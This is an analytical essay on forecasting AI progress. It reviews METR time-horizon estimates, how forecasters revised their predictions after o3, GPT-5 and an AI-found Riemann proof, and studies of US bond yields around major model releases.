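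Transformer's *Against the METR graph* and METR itself both argue against reading METR's chart as a forecast of when AI will replace office workers, as many people do. The chart's human completion times come from people with little background on the task, such as a new hire or a freelancer, so an experienced employee would often be faster. Its tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tested whether the trend holds in other fields and found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and results that nobody can score by formula.

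METR's November update included tasks that need more judgement. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI for METR's own use, and METR staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). There was some progress, though. Staff rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

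Naam used data that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside the companies to estimate 80 percent time horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's tasks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

If real-world horizons grow as fast as METR's, a 33-fold gap delays timelines by only five doublings, or about 18 months at the latest rate. But Naam thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR-based estimates did. If that continues, no fixed delay will be long enough to account for the gap.

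Four months of data from one company is weak evidence of a trend. Naam's critics have also objected that some of the internal tasks may be impossible, and that Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable data, may be far ahead of both companies. A high failure rate could be partly due to employees giving AI the tasks they are stuck on.

### Same benchmarks, different dates

The choices described so far are enough to produce very different dates from one measurement. Suppose forecasters agree that the horizon was 40 hours in November 2026, and want to know when AI will be able to do long research projects on its own:

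| What the forecaster thinks AI needs | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| A one-month horizon (170 working hours) | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| A one-year horizon (2,000 working hours) | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 |
| A one-year horizon on real work, if METR's tasks overstate it 33-fold | Early 2030 | Early 2033 |

The dates span almost six years, and all of them assume that doubling continues at a steady rate. Someone who expects growth to slow, as the LEAP experts apparently did, can arrive at a date decades away.

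Forecast dates also depend on the method used. Lifland and colleagues applied several methods to METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, and the median dates for a superhuman AI researcher ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028. Only some of the methods included the assumption that AI would keep speeding up its own development.

The deepest disagreement is probably over whether AI will keep speeding up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that nothing it observed would stop progress accelerating further. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats the same finding as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but as only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. More research labour has roughly doubled the pace without a shortage of computing power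 preventing it, which rules out the strictest views of how much computing power limits progress. A shortage could still slow progress later, when there are far more ideas than computers to test them on.

Outsiders also have to decide how much to trust METR, because they can't examine much of its evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help competitors. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Careful readers who accept every published number can therefore still disagree about how far to move their dates.

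## How do forecasters react to new results, and do they revise enough?

To judge whether people reacted sensibly to a result, one needs their forecasts from before and after it, and the outcome. Few people have left such a record about AI, because most publish a forecast only once or give dates that are still years away. AI Digest's survey, described in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), comes close, partly by luck. In it, 421 people predicted where a set of AI benchmarks and other indicators would stand at the end of 2025. The survey opened on 30 November 2024, when many people in the field were arguing about whether progress had hit a wall, and closed on 20 January 2025. In between, OpenAI announced o3, which scored far better than its predecessors on some of those benchmarks.

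### Before and after o3

The biggest jump was on FrontierMath, where OpenAI reported a score of about 25 percent for o3, up from a previous best of 2 percent. People who answered before the announcement were predicting the best score of late 2025, and o3 beat their median forecast by the end of 2024.

People who answered after the o3 announcement gave much higher forecasts, which turned out somewhat too high. The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7 percent. According to Epoch AI, the earlier median forecast was about 30 points too low and the later one about 10 points too high, so they were roughly 11 and 51 percent. (Epoch AI writes "30%" and "10%", but these must be percentage points, because o3 had beaten the earlier median.) The median rose by about 40 points, when a rise of 30 would have been accurate.

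The two medians come from different people, who chose when to answer. AI Digest recruited through its newsletter and posts on X, and well-known forecasters such as Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt shared their own answers, which may have brought in followers with similar views. A change in who answered probably can't explain a rise from 11 to 51 percent, but it could explain much of the 10-point overshoot.

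An inflated starting score could also explain the overshoot. The 25 percent came from OpenAI's own testing of o3. Epoch AI, whose tests determined the answer to the forecasting question, measured o3's highest score at about 18.7 percent. The later respondents in effect expected o3's score to double, from 25 to about 51. On Epoch AI's tests, the best score slightly more than doubled, from 18.7 to 40.7. If the later respondents were predicting a multiple of the current score, they judged the pace well but started from a number that was a third too high.

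Some specialists also overshot. In May 2025, Epoch AI's analyst expected the score to clearly pass 50 percent by the end of the year, and thought even 75 percent was reasonable. About three quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level, and models seemed likely to solve most of those. The analyst later blamed the overestimate partly on treating the difficulty levels as a guide to what AI could solve, and partly on reading too much into o3.

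### How the 2025 forecasts turned out

These are the medians for all respondents, early and late together:

| Question for the end of 2025 | Figure when the survey ran | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing issues in real software | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
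| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = a reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks very accurate because it combines one group's forecasts, which were far too low, with another's, which were somewhat too high. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well either group understood what was happening.

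SWE-bench Verified is the only benchmark on which the median forecast was too high, and here too o3's announced score overstated the model's performance. That score, 71.7 percent, counted the best of five attempts at each problem, while the survey's question allowed only one. With one attempt, the best score in December 2024 was 62 percent. Someone who started from 72 percent and expected the remaining progress to be fast, as several respondents did, would have forecast a score near 90 percent.

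The questionnaire understated the best Cybench score as 35 percent because AI Digest didn't know that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45 percent for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Adding that gain to 45 gives 72 percent, still 10 points below the actual result. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations respondents had written, and suspected that some people hadn't extrapolated the trend and that others expected companies to keep quiet about models that are good at hacking.

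The revenue forecast was the worst miss, and an outdated baseline may have contributed. The questionnaire's baseline of $4.7 billion used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but by the end of that year the three companies' combined rate was around $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the questionnaire's baseline. Applying the same growth to $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, so the outdated figure may account for about 40 percent of the gap between the median forecast and the actual $30.4 billion. The rest of the gap reflects nearly fivefold growth in a year, which hardly anyone in the sample foresaw.

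AI Digest's respondents had good reason to use the number they were given because the organisers had looked it up, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's participants saw a number from a wheel of fortune. Even so, whoever writes the background section of a questionnaire influences the forecast, as the wheel influenced those participants' estimates.

Although half of these respondents expected HLMI by 2030, the group underestimated how fast companies would earn money from AI. They also overestimated public concern about technology, which hardly changed. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, describes a similar split in an older set of predictions, Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, where the technical forecasts held up and most of the political and cultural ones didn't. Public opinion lacks the kind of trend line that people can extend to forecast benchmark results.

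Respondents could also give a range that they thought was 80 percent likely to contain the answer. On the five benchmarks, 70 to 87 percent of the ranges contained the answer, with an average of 81 percent, so the group judged its own uncertainty fairly well there. On revenue, only 58 percent of the ranges contained the answer.

### The tournament of 2022

Forecasts from before ChatGPT fared much worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 superforecasters and subject experts who made predictions between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer, and four of the AI questions stand out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what then happened:

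| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the probability of all four occurring would be 1 in 500 under the experts' forecasts and 1 in 32,000 under the superforecasters'. They aren't independent, because all four depend on how quickly language models improved. Treated as a single observation, they still favour the experts by about two and a half to one, the ratio of the average probabilities (24.6% to 9.7%). This is modest evidence, and it doesn't show that superforecasters can't forecast AI.

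Superforecasters and experts both greatly overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, but the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Neither group's forecasters, as individuals, did better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the median didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

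Forecasts based on trend lines come out too low when a trend speeds up. Todd argued in March 2025 that the four main drivers of AI progress would continue through 2028, and so far they have. But the numbers Todd gave for a mere "continuation of trend" by the end of 2026 turned out too low.

The superforecasters seem to have learned from their misses, since those on the LEAP panel raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did.

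### Forecasts that the Riemann proof overtook

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checkers.

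Forecasters had been moving in the right direction for a year. In November 2025 the median on Metaculus was December 2059, in a question about all the remaining Millennium Prize problems that drew about 20 forecasters. On a separate question about Riemann alone, the median was in the 2040s as late as July 2026 and had reached 2035 just before the proof, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Without news, these dates should have drifted slightly later. Instead they came forward by about 24 years and were still nine years too late. In October the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050, as Häggström (2026) recalls in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*

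A run of revisions in one direction is the usual sign of under-reaction. Part of the reason here may be that some forecasts were stale. Mowshowitz points out that many Metaculus users don't keep their numbers up to date, so people who were paying attention probably expected a proof somewhat sooner than 2035. Stale forecasts also make the average lag in Coibion and Gorodnichenko's model of inflation forecasts.

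Good evidence also arrived late. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), a research version of Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann Hypothesis in August, but it raised the share of the relevant points (the "zeros" of a function) known to satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved". On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, each settling a known open problem, and one of them dealt with a weaker version of the hypothesis. Alpöge's timeline of the work runs from that date to 16 November, so anyone who waited for a clear public sign had about six weeks to revise. The evening before the announcement, someone at a dinner asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether AI still needed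 several more years to prove the hypothesis. He answered that one couldn't be sure of such things any more (*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

#### LEAP's forecast for the Millennium Prize problems

In 2025 the median expert on the LEAP panel thought it 60 percent likely that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The experts differed widely, with 81 percent for the top quartile and 30 percent for the bottom (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). For 2030 the median was about 20 percent among both experts and superforecasters.

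AI solved two Millennium Prize problems in 2026. In September, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million (Daily Baltic, *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed*, 2026). AI solved the Riemann hypothesis ten weeks later.

LEAP's question is formally still open. In the Forecasting Research Institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explained that "solved" means the Clay Mathematics Institute says so. The institute waits at least two years after publication and requires general acceptance among mathematicians. Mayland therefore gave only 2 percent for 2027, 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040. His 2027 forecast will almost certainly score well, although AI solved the problem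 more than a year before the deadline.

The rule makes the panel's 20 percent for 2030 hard to interpret, since some of the doubt may have been about administrative delay. The Clay Institute took seven years over the Poincaré conjecture, the only prize problem that people had solved before. But even a seven-year delay explains little of the doubt about 2040, because any solution found before 2033 would still be recognized in time. If the question resolves as expected, a forecaster who said 81 percent will have a squared error of 0.04, and one who said 30 percent will have a squared error of 0.49.

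#### Did general timelines move afterwards?

Forecasters revised their expectations in mathematics immediately, possibly by too much. P versus NP, another Millennium Prize problem, is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In the week of the Riemann proof, a prediction market's price for someone settling it before 2028 rose from 5 percent to over 50 percent. Mowshowitz called this an over-reaction, but said that 5 percent had been too low and that the prices for some later years were still too low.

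If prices are right on average, an event priced at 5 percent should climb to 50 percent at most one time in ten. Events priced at 50 percent happen half the time, so if the climb were more common, events priced at 5 percent would happen more than 5 percent of the time. Either the proof was news that justified such a rare climb, or one of the two prices was wrong.

The best-documented recent revision to forecasts about AI in general came ten days before the proof, when Lifland and colleagues moved their dates to 2027, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. LEAP collected its AGI dates in the spring. If a forecaster shortened their timeline in late November, it would be hard to tell whether they were responding to METR's report, the Riemann result, or the October papers.

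How far an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis should move a forecaster's timeline depends on how closely they think proving theorems is connected with other abilities. Suppose someone gives a 30 percent chance to AI automating most office work by 2030. If they think a proof in 2026 is three times as likely if that happens than if it doesn't, their odds go from 3:7 to 9:7, and the probability rises to 56 percent. If they think it is only 1.2 times as likely, the probability rises to 34 percent.

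Häggström, a mathematician who already had very short timelines, is at the high end of reactions to new results. Häggström argues that mathematics has much in common with AI research, as do programming and cybersecurity, where AI has also improved enormously in the past year. The usual reply is that the problem must have been easier than people thought. Nate Soares, whom Häggström quotes, accepts this but adds that finding much better AI algorithms might then also be easier than people think.

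The better reason for a small revision is that a computer can check a proof but not most office work. METR's recent tests are consistent with this, since the models did badly on tasks that need judgement. AI research falls somewhere in the middle because some of it is easy to score, such as making a program run faster, and some is hard to score, such as choosing which experiment to run.

People who named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign have less freedom to leave their forecasts unchanged. In 2024 the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said that an AI able to prove it was "not one I'd want to meet". A forecaster who said something similar and now keeps the same dates should explain what has changed.

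### GPT-5 and longer timelines

New results don't always lead forecasters to expect AI milestones sooner. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought AI that could do all of AI research and development by itself was 25 percent likely by the start of 2029 and 50 percent likely by the start of 2033. After OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, Greenblatt lowered these estimates to about 15 and 45 percent.

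Greenblatt had thought a leap in AI progress was plausible in 2025 as companies trained models much more heavily by trial and error, but it didn't happen. Progress that year was faster than the historical rate, but the data also fit a one-time jump when o3 came out, followed by a return to nearly the old rate. Greenblatt settled on a forecast that the time horizon would double every 170 days for the next two years.

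The rest of the argument is that AI research would be hard to fully automate before 2029 unless progress speeds up beyond the trend. AI would first have to complete month-long tasks 80 percent of the time. Getting there by the start of 2028 would require the length of tasks AI can complete to double every 96 days, which Greenblatt thought about 25 percent likely. Automating the engineering side of research would then probably take well over a year, and automating all of AI research perhaps another three to eighteen months.

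Greenblatt also gave a reason to raise the 2033 probability. A year of growth at or above the trend makes it less likely that progress is about to level off. Greenblatt thought this reason was valid but weaker than the case for lowering the probability, so it fell by only five points.

A reader asked whether this was too much to conclude from one release. Greenblatt's argument used the whole year's results, and GPT-5 was one data point among several. But the objection has some force, because outsiders see only what companies choose to release. OpenAI may have wanted the cheapest model that could match its competitors, in which case GPT-5 reflected OpenAI's business more than the limits of the technology.

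Progress then sped up. Doubling every 170 days from GPT-5's level would have brought the horizon to about 15 hours by November 2026, but GPT-6 Astra's was about a work week. Reaching that level in 15 months means doubling about every 110 days, much closer to the 96 days that Greenblatt had thought unlikely. Greenblatt seems to have made the same mistake as Todd in the same year, expecting a faster trend to fall back towards the old one. The probabilities haven't been proved wrong, however, because an event with a 15 percent chance of happening by 2029 can still happen.

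### Too little or too much?

Coibion and Gorodnichenko's test, which checks whether outcomes land beyond revised forecasts or short of them, needs many revisions with known outcomes. For AI there are a handful of usable cases, and two of the four below rest on partial outcomes:

| Forecast | Revision | What followed | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents: FrontierMath score | About 11% → about 51% after o3 | 40.7% | Over-reaction |
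| Metaculus: date of a Riemann proof | 2059 → 2040s → 2035 | 2026 | Under-reaction |
| Greenblatt: growth of time horizons | Slower than hoped, 170 days per doubling, after GPT-5 | About 110 days per doubling | Over-reaction |
| AI Futures Project: speed-up of AI research | Dates slightly earlier in August 2026 | In November, a speed-up its model had given under 4% | Under-reaction |

The pattern resembles what Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found outside AI, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. People revised their forecasts a lot after o3 and GPT-5, each of which was a single release. The evidence on mathematics in 2026 was large and came from many sources, and the Metaculus date lagged behind it. But someone could interpret the same four rows differently, for instance as showing that enthusiasts overreact and crowds lag.

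The Riemann row is also a biased example. The table includes it because the hypothesis was proved surprisingly early, and any forecast will look slow next to an event picked for that reason. In November 2025 the same Metaculus forecasters put P versus NP at 2072 and the Yang–Mills problem at 2052. If those two stay open for decades, the dates may turn out to be accurate or even too early, but they will get little attention. A fair test would score the forecasts for all six problems, which could take a lifetime.

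Many of the worst misses can't go in the table because they don't show how anyone responded to news. The 2022 tournament, Cybench and the revenue question show only that forecasts were too low. A forecaster who starts far too low can revise by the amount each result justifies and still be too low until they catch up.

There are also fewer resolved forecasts than it seems. AI Digest asked eleven questions, and one became unanswerable when OpenAI dropped "persuasion" from the list of risks it rates. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected the same to happen to a question about OpenAI's rating for biological and similar weapons, because the company had redrawn its categories, but Epoch AI later counted it as a yes. Most of the remaining questions depend on the same few companies' models, so if progress had stalled that year, the cautious forecasters would have looked wise.

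The tournament still has 134 unresolved questions, and the next batch will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and experts gave it 9 percent.

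## Do bond markets react when a new AI model is released?

Yields on long-dated US government bonds fell by about a tenth of a percentage point, on average, in the weeks around major AI releases between late 2022 and the end of 2025. Economists disagree about why. Investors may have lowered their expectations for growth, or they may have raised them and concluded that the government would have less trouble paying its debts.

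Investors have more reason to correct bond prices than Metaculus users have to update their forecasts, because holding a mispriced bond loses them money, while an outdated forecast loses a user only a few points.

### Why bond prices depend on beliefs about AI

Someone who buys a 30-year bond gives up money today for money in 30 years. People have less reason to buy one if they expect AI to make them much richer by then, because extra money will matter less to them, and no reason if they expect AI to kill everyone first. In both cases, borrowers have to offer a higher *real* interest rate, the rate after inflation, to find lenders. Uncertainty, however, pushes real rates down, because people who can't tell how well off they will be tend to save more in case things go badly.

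A simple version of the theory is:

real rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly chance of an extreme outcome − ½γ² × variance of growth

Here γ measures how fast the value of extra money falls as people get richer. If γ is 2, doubling someone's spending cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter of what it was. The real rate would then rise by 6 percentage points if investors raised their growth forecast from 2 to 5 percent a year. A 1 percent yearly chance of extinction would add 1 point, as would a 1 percent yearly chance of such abundance that nobody needed money, because a bond is worthless in either case.

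Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) used this reasoning in *AGI and the EMH* to argue that investors didn't expect transformative AI, good or bad, within 30 years, because real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. Either the investors were right or they were badly underestimating AI. The argument depends on knowing how high rates would have been without AI, but ageing populations and government borrowing also affect rates. Changes in rates over a few weeks are easier to interpret because these other influences hardly change in that time.

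Model releases are the closest AI equivalent to inflation announcements, but they seldom come with a published forecast to compare them with. Researchers can therefore see whether yields moved, but can't calculate how far they moved per unit of surprise.

### Thirty releases

Andrews and Farboodi (2025) ran this kind of test in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* and extended it in July 2026. They tracked yields on ordinary and inflation-protected US government bonds (Treasuries) around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They looked first at the 15 trading days before and after each release, and then at the 30 before and after.

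The releases came so close together that these windows overlap. Sixteen of the 30 dates were in 2025, so with the longer window an average trading day that year fell inside about four windows at once. Andrews and Farboodi handled this with a regression:

daily change in yield = sum of α(*j*) over all releases, where *j* is the number of days since that release + error

If a day falls 3 days after one release and 10 days before another, the regression models that day's change in yield with α(3) + α(−10). The sum of the α's across the window gives the total change around a typical release. The method assumes that every release has the same effect, but the effects of GPT-4 and Grok 1.5 can't have been quite the same.

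Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Plenty of other news moved bonds in those years, so Andrews and Farboodi checked how often chance would produce such a fall. They drew 5,000 sets of random placebo dates, each with as many dates per calendar year as the real releases, and reran the regression on each set. They also kept the real dates and shifted the yield data backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. This second check allows for companies timing releases in response to each other, but it meant dropping releases after early July 2025.

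These are the p-values, roughly the chance of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect. They include a correction for testing many maturities.

| Releases | Check | 15 days each side | 30 days each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 after which Metaculus moved earlier | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 after which Metaculus moved earlier | Shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
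| 13 after which Metaculus moved later | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 after which Metaculus moved later | Shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence of a reaction across all 30 releases is moderate. The short window passes the usual 5 percent threshold when compared with random dates, but the long one, which Andrews and Farboodi treat as their baseline, doesn't. Doubling the smaller p-value to account for testing both windows gives 0.078.

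The timing is also a little odd, because yields start to fall 10 to 15 trading days (two to three weeks) before a release. Some outsiders see models early, and METR had GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did, but that explains only one week. Either rumours spread sooner or part of the fall is unrelated to the release.

The fall around the 17 good-news releases doesn't depend on a few unusual dates. GPT-4 and Claude 1 both came out on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, but dropping any single date changes little. With any three dates dropped, the fall remains, though it sometimes loses statistical significance. It also remains after controlling for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. When Andrews and Farboodi drew their placebo dates from Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or big technology conferences, the fall still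 looked unusual at long maturities.

### Good news and bad news about AI

Because a release can disappoint, Andrews and Farboodi grouped releases by whether forecasts of the first general AI system moved earlier or later. They compared the median date on Metaculus's long-running question 15 trading days before each release with the median 15 days after. The date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell clearly around the releases where the date moved earlier and did not change significantly around the others.

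A significant result in one group but not the other doesn't prove that the groups differ, especially when both are small. Andrews and Farboodi's better evidence is a rank correlation across all 30 releases. The further forward the Metaculus date moved, the more yields tended to fall. The corrected p-value was 0.003 in the short window but 0.441 in the long one, so this correlation depends on the choice of window even more than the average fall does.

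If faster AI progress lowers yields, slower progress should raise them, but yields didn't rise around the 13 releases that seemed to signal slower progress. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that these releases weren't really bad news about AI progress. In another Metaculus question they examined, the probability that human-level AI will exist before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around those 13 releases, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17. But that probability has been above 95 percent since autumn 2023 and can hardly rise further, so nearly all of this evidence comes from the earliest releases.

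Part of the explanation may also be that the date slips when there is no news. The window around each release spans about six weeks, and the date could slip by about six weeks in that time without any news. A release after which it slipped by only two weeks was therefore mildly good news, but sorting releases only by the direction of the change counts it as bad.

### From yields to beliefs

To infer a change in beliefs from the fall, Andrews and Farboodi used a model close to the formula above, with γ = 2. They found that the rates inflation-protected bonds imply for ten years ahead and beyond fell by 0.098 points per release relative to other dates. Greater uncertainty about long-run growth would have lowered the most distant rates the most, because possible outcomes spread further apart each year. They found almost no such pattern, so greater uncertainty seems to explain little of the fall.

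The remaining explanations for the fall in yields are changes in expected growth and in the perceived chance of extreme outcomes. If the whole fall came from growth, investors lowered their forecast of yearly consumption growth by 0.098 ÷ 2 = 0.049 percentage points per release. If it all came from extreme outcomes, they lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or limitless abundance by 0.098 percentage points.

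Both figures are hard to believe when multiplied by 30 releases. The growth forecast would have dropped by 1.47 percentage points, most of a normal year's growth. The yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have dropped by 2.93 points, so it would have to have been at least that high in 2022. That yearly chance adds up to about 59 percent over 30 years, and hardly any investor can have believed that when real rates were as low as Chow and colleagues described. Yields may partly recover between releases, in which case multiplying by 30 overstates the change.

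Bond prices also provide direct evidence that changed expectations of extreme outcomes were not the only cause. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-protected bonds equally worthless, so a lower chance of it should raise both prices in the same proportion. But at maturities of nine years or longer, ordinary bonds gained more than inflation-protected ones. Investors may also have lowered their long-run inflation forecasts.

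Andrews and Farboodi's interpretation has shifted. In an October 2025 commentary, *Bond market signals blur AI's optimistic narrative*, they wrote that investors seemed "unconvinced that the technology will generate sustained or widespread growth". In their July 2026 paper, they conclude that investors take the possibility of economy-wide effects seriously. These views are compatible, because AI could transform the economy and still leave most people with less to spend. But the shift shows that the fall in yields, by itself, can be interpreted in more than one way. Andrews had expected yields to rise, and told MIT Sloan in *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* that seeing them decline was "very, very surprising".

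### Could faster growth lower yields?

*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) argues that good news about AI should lower Treasury yields because it makes the government's debt safer. When the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises almost automatically, while spending on programmes such as Medicare depends mostly on the number of older people. The paper cites official rules of thumb under which productivity growth that is 0.1 percentage points slower for a decade reduces revenue by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion.

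By their calculation, 0.1 points of extra yearly productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt and cut yields by about 0.7 points. They measured a fall in yields of 0.09 points over 15 days around 17 earlier releases. To explain that fall, investors would need to have raised their growth forecast by only about 0.013 points per release, or 0.4 points over 30 releases. A rise that small is much easier to believe than a drop of 1.47 points.

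The theory is weaker if Congress returns the windfall as tax cuts, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s, or if AI creates new costs. Bove (2026) reports in Fortune that economists at Brookings and the Federal Reserve estimate AI could cut US deficits by $2.2 trillion by 2036, but that the disruption it causes could cancel more than half of those savings.

Andrews and Farboodi looked for a sign of safer debt in credit default swaps, which insure against a US government default, and found no clear movement around releases. This doesn't rule the theory out, because default swaps may not reflect such a change. In *America's Risky Debt*, Lustig (2026) reports that news about deficits moves Treasury yields without any systematic effect on default swaps. The news changes inflation expectations, the extra return investors want for holding long bonds (the *term premium*), and what they will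 pay for the safety of Treasuries.

Other explanations concern who gains from AI. If the gains go mainly to people who own shares, people who hold safe bonds may expect to be poorer even as the economy booms, and so save more. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (Maresca, 2026) presents a model in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss a model by the economist Ricardo Caballero in which AI enriches wealthy households, who save much of the gain and push rates down. But in a different model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), expecting such AI raises interest rates substantially, so theory alone evidently doesn't settle whether rates rise or fall.

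If AI news made shareholders richer, share prices should rise around model releases. Andrews and Farboodi found no unusual movement in the S&P 500 or Nvidia's shares, apart from brief stretches early in the window. Share prices are noisy, so this is only weak evidence against the idea.

### Open-weight models

Nearly all the models in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample are closed, so users can reach them only through the company. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Its sample had 47 releases from late 2022 to August 2025, 23 of them open.

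Yields on 30-year Treasuries fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around releases of closed models, as before, but rose by 0.11 to 0.15 percentage points around releases of open models. Across all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero.

This difference is hard to explain if yields simply track AI progress. Metaculus users moved their AGI dates by similar amounts after both kinds of release, so yields should have moved the same way if investors had cared only about how soon powerful AI would arrive. The models' country of origin and distance from the frontier didn't explain the difference. Björkegren suggests that investors may expect open models to spread the gains more widely or lead more firms to borrow and invest.

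The rise around open releases is the less certain half of the result. In some of Björkegren's checks, such as those using shorter windows, it was hard to distinguish from the general trend, though the gap between open and closed releases was more robust. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 open-weight releases from Meta and DeepSeek, yields still fell around the releases after which the Metaculus date moved earlier, though less significantly.

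Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later. Combining open and closed releases could hide a difference if their effects are opposite, and separate estimates for each type were too imprecise to show whether it did. This comparison is therefore less reliable than the finding of an overall fall around closed releases.

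### Shorter windows

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, object that windows lasting weeks pick up too much unrelated news. They used three-day windows around each of 26 model releases up to September 2025. Ten-year yields fell by about 1 percentage point in total over those 75 trading days, but rose by more than 2 points over the whole period from January 2020. Most of these falls were only marginally significant.

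Christensen and Rudebusch also corrected the date for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google made available on 11 December 2024, not 30 January 2025 as Andrews and Farboodi listed. One wrong date in 30 shouldn't matter much, since dropping a single date changed the results little.

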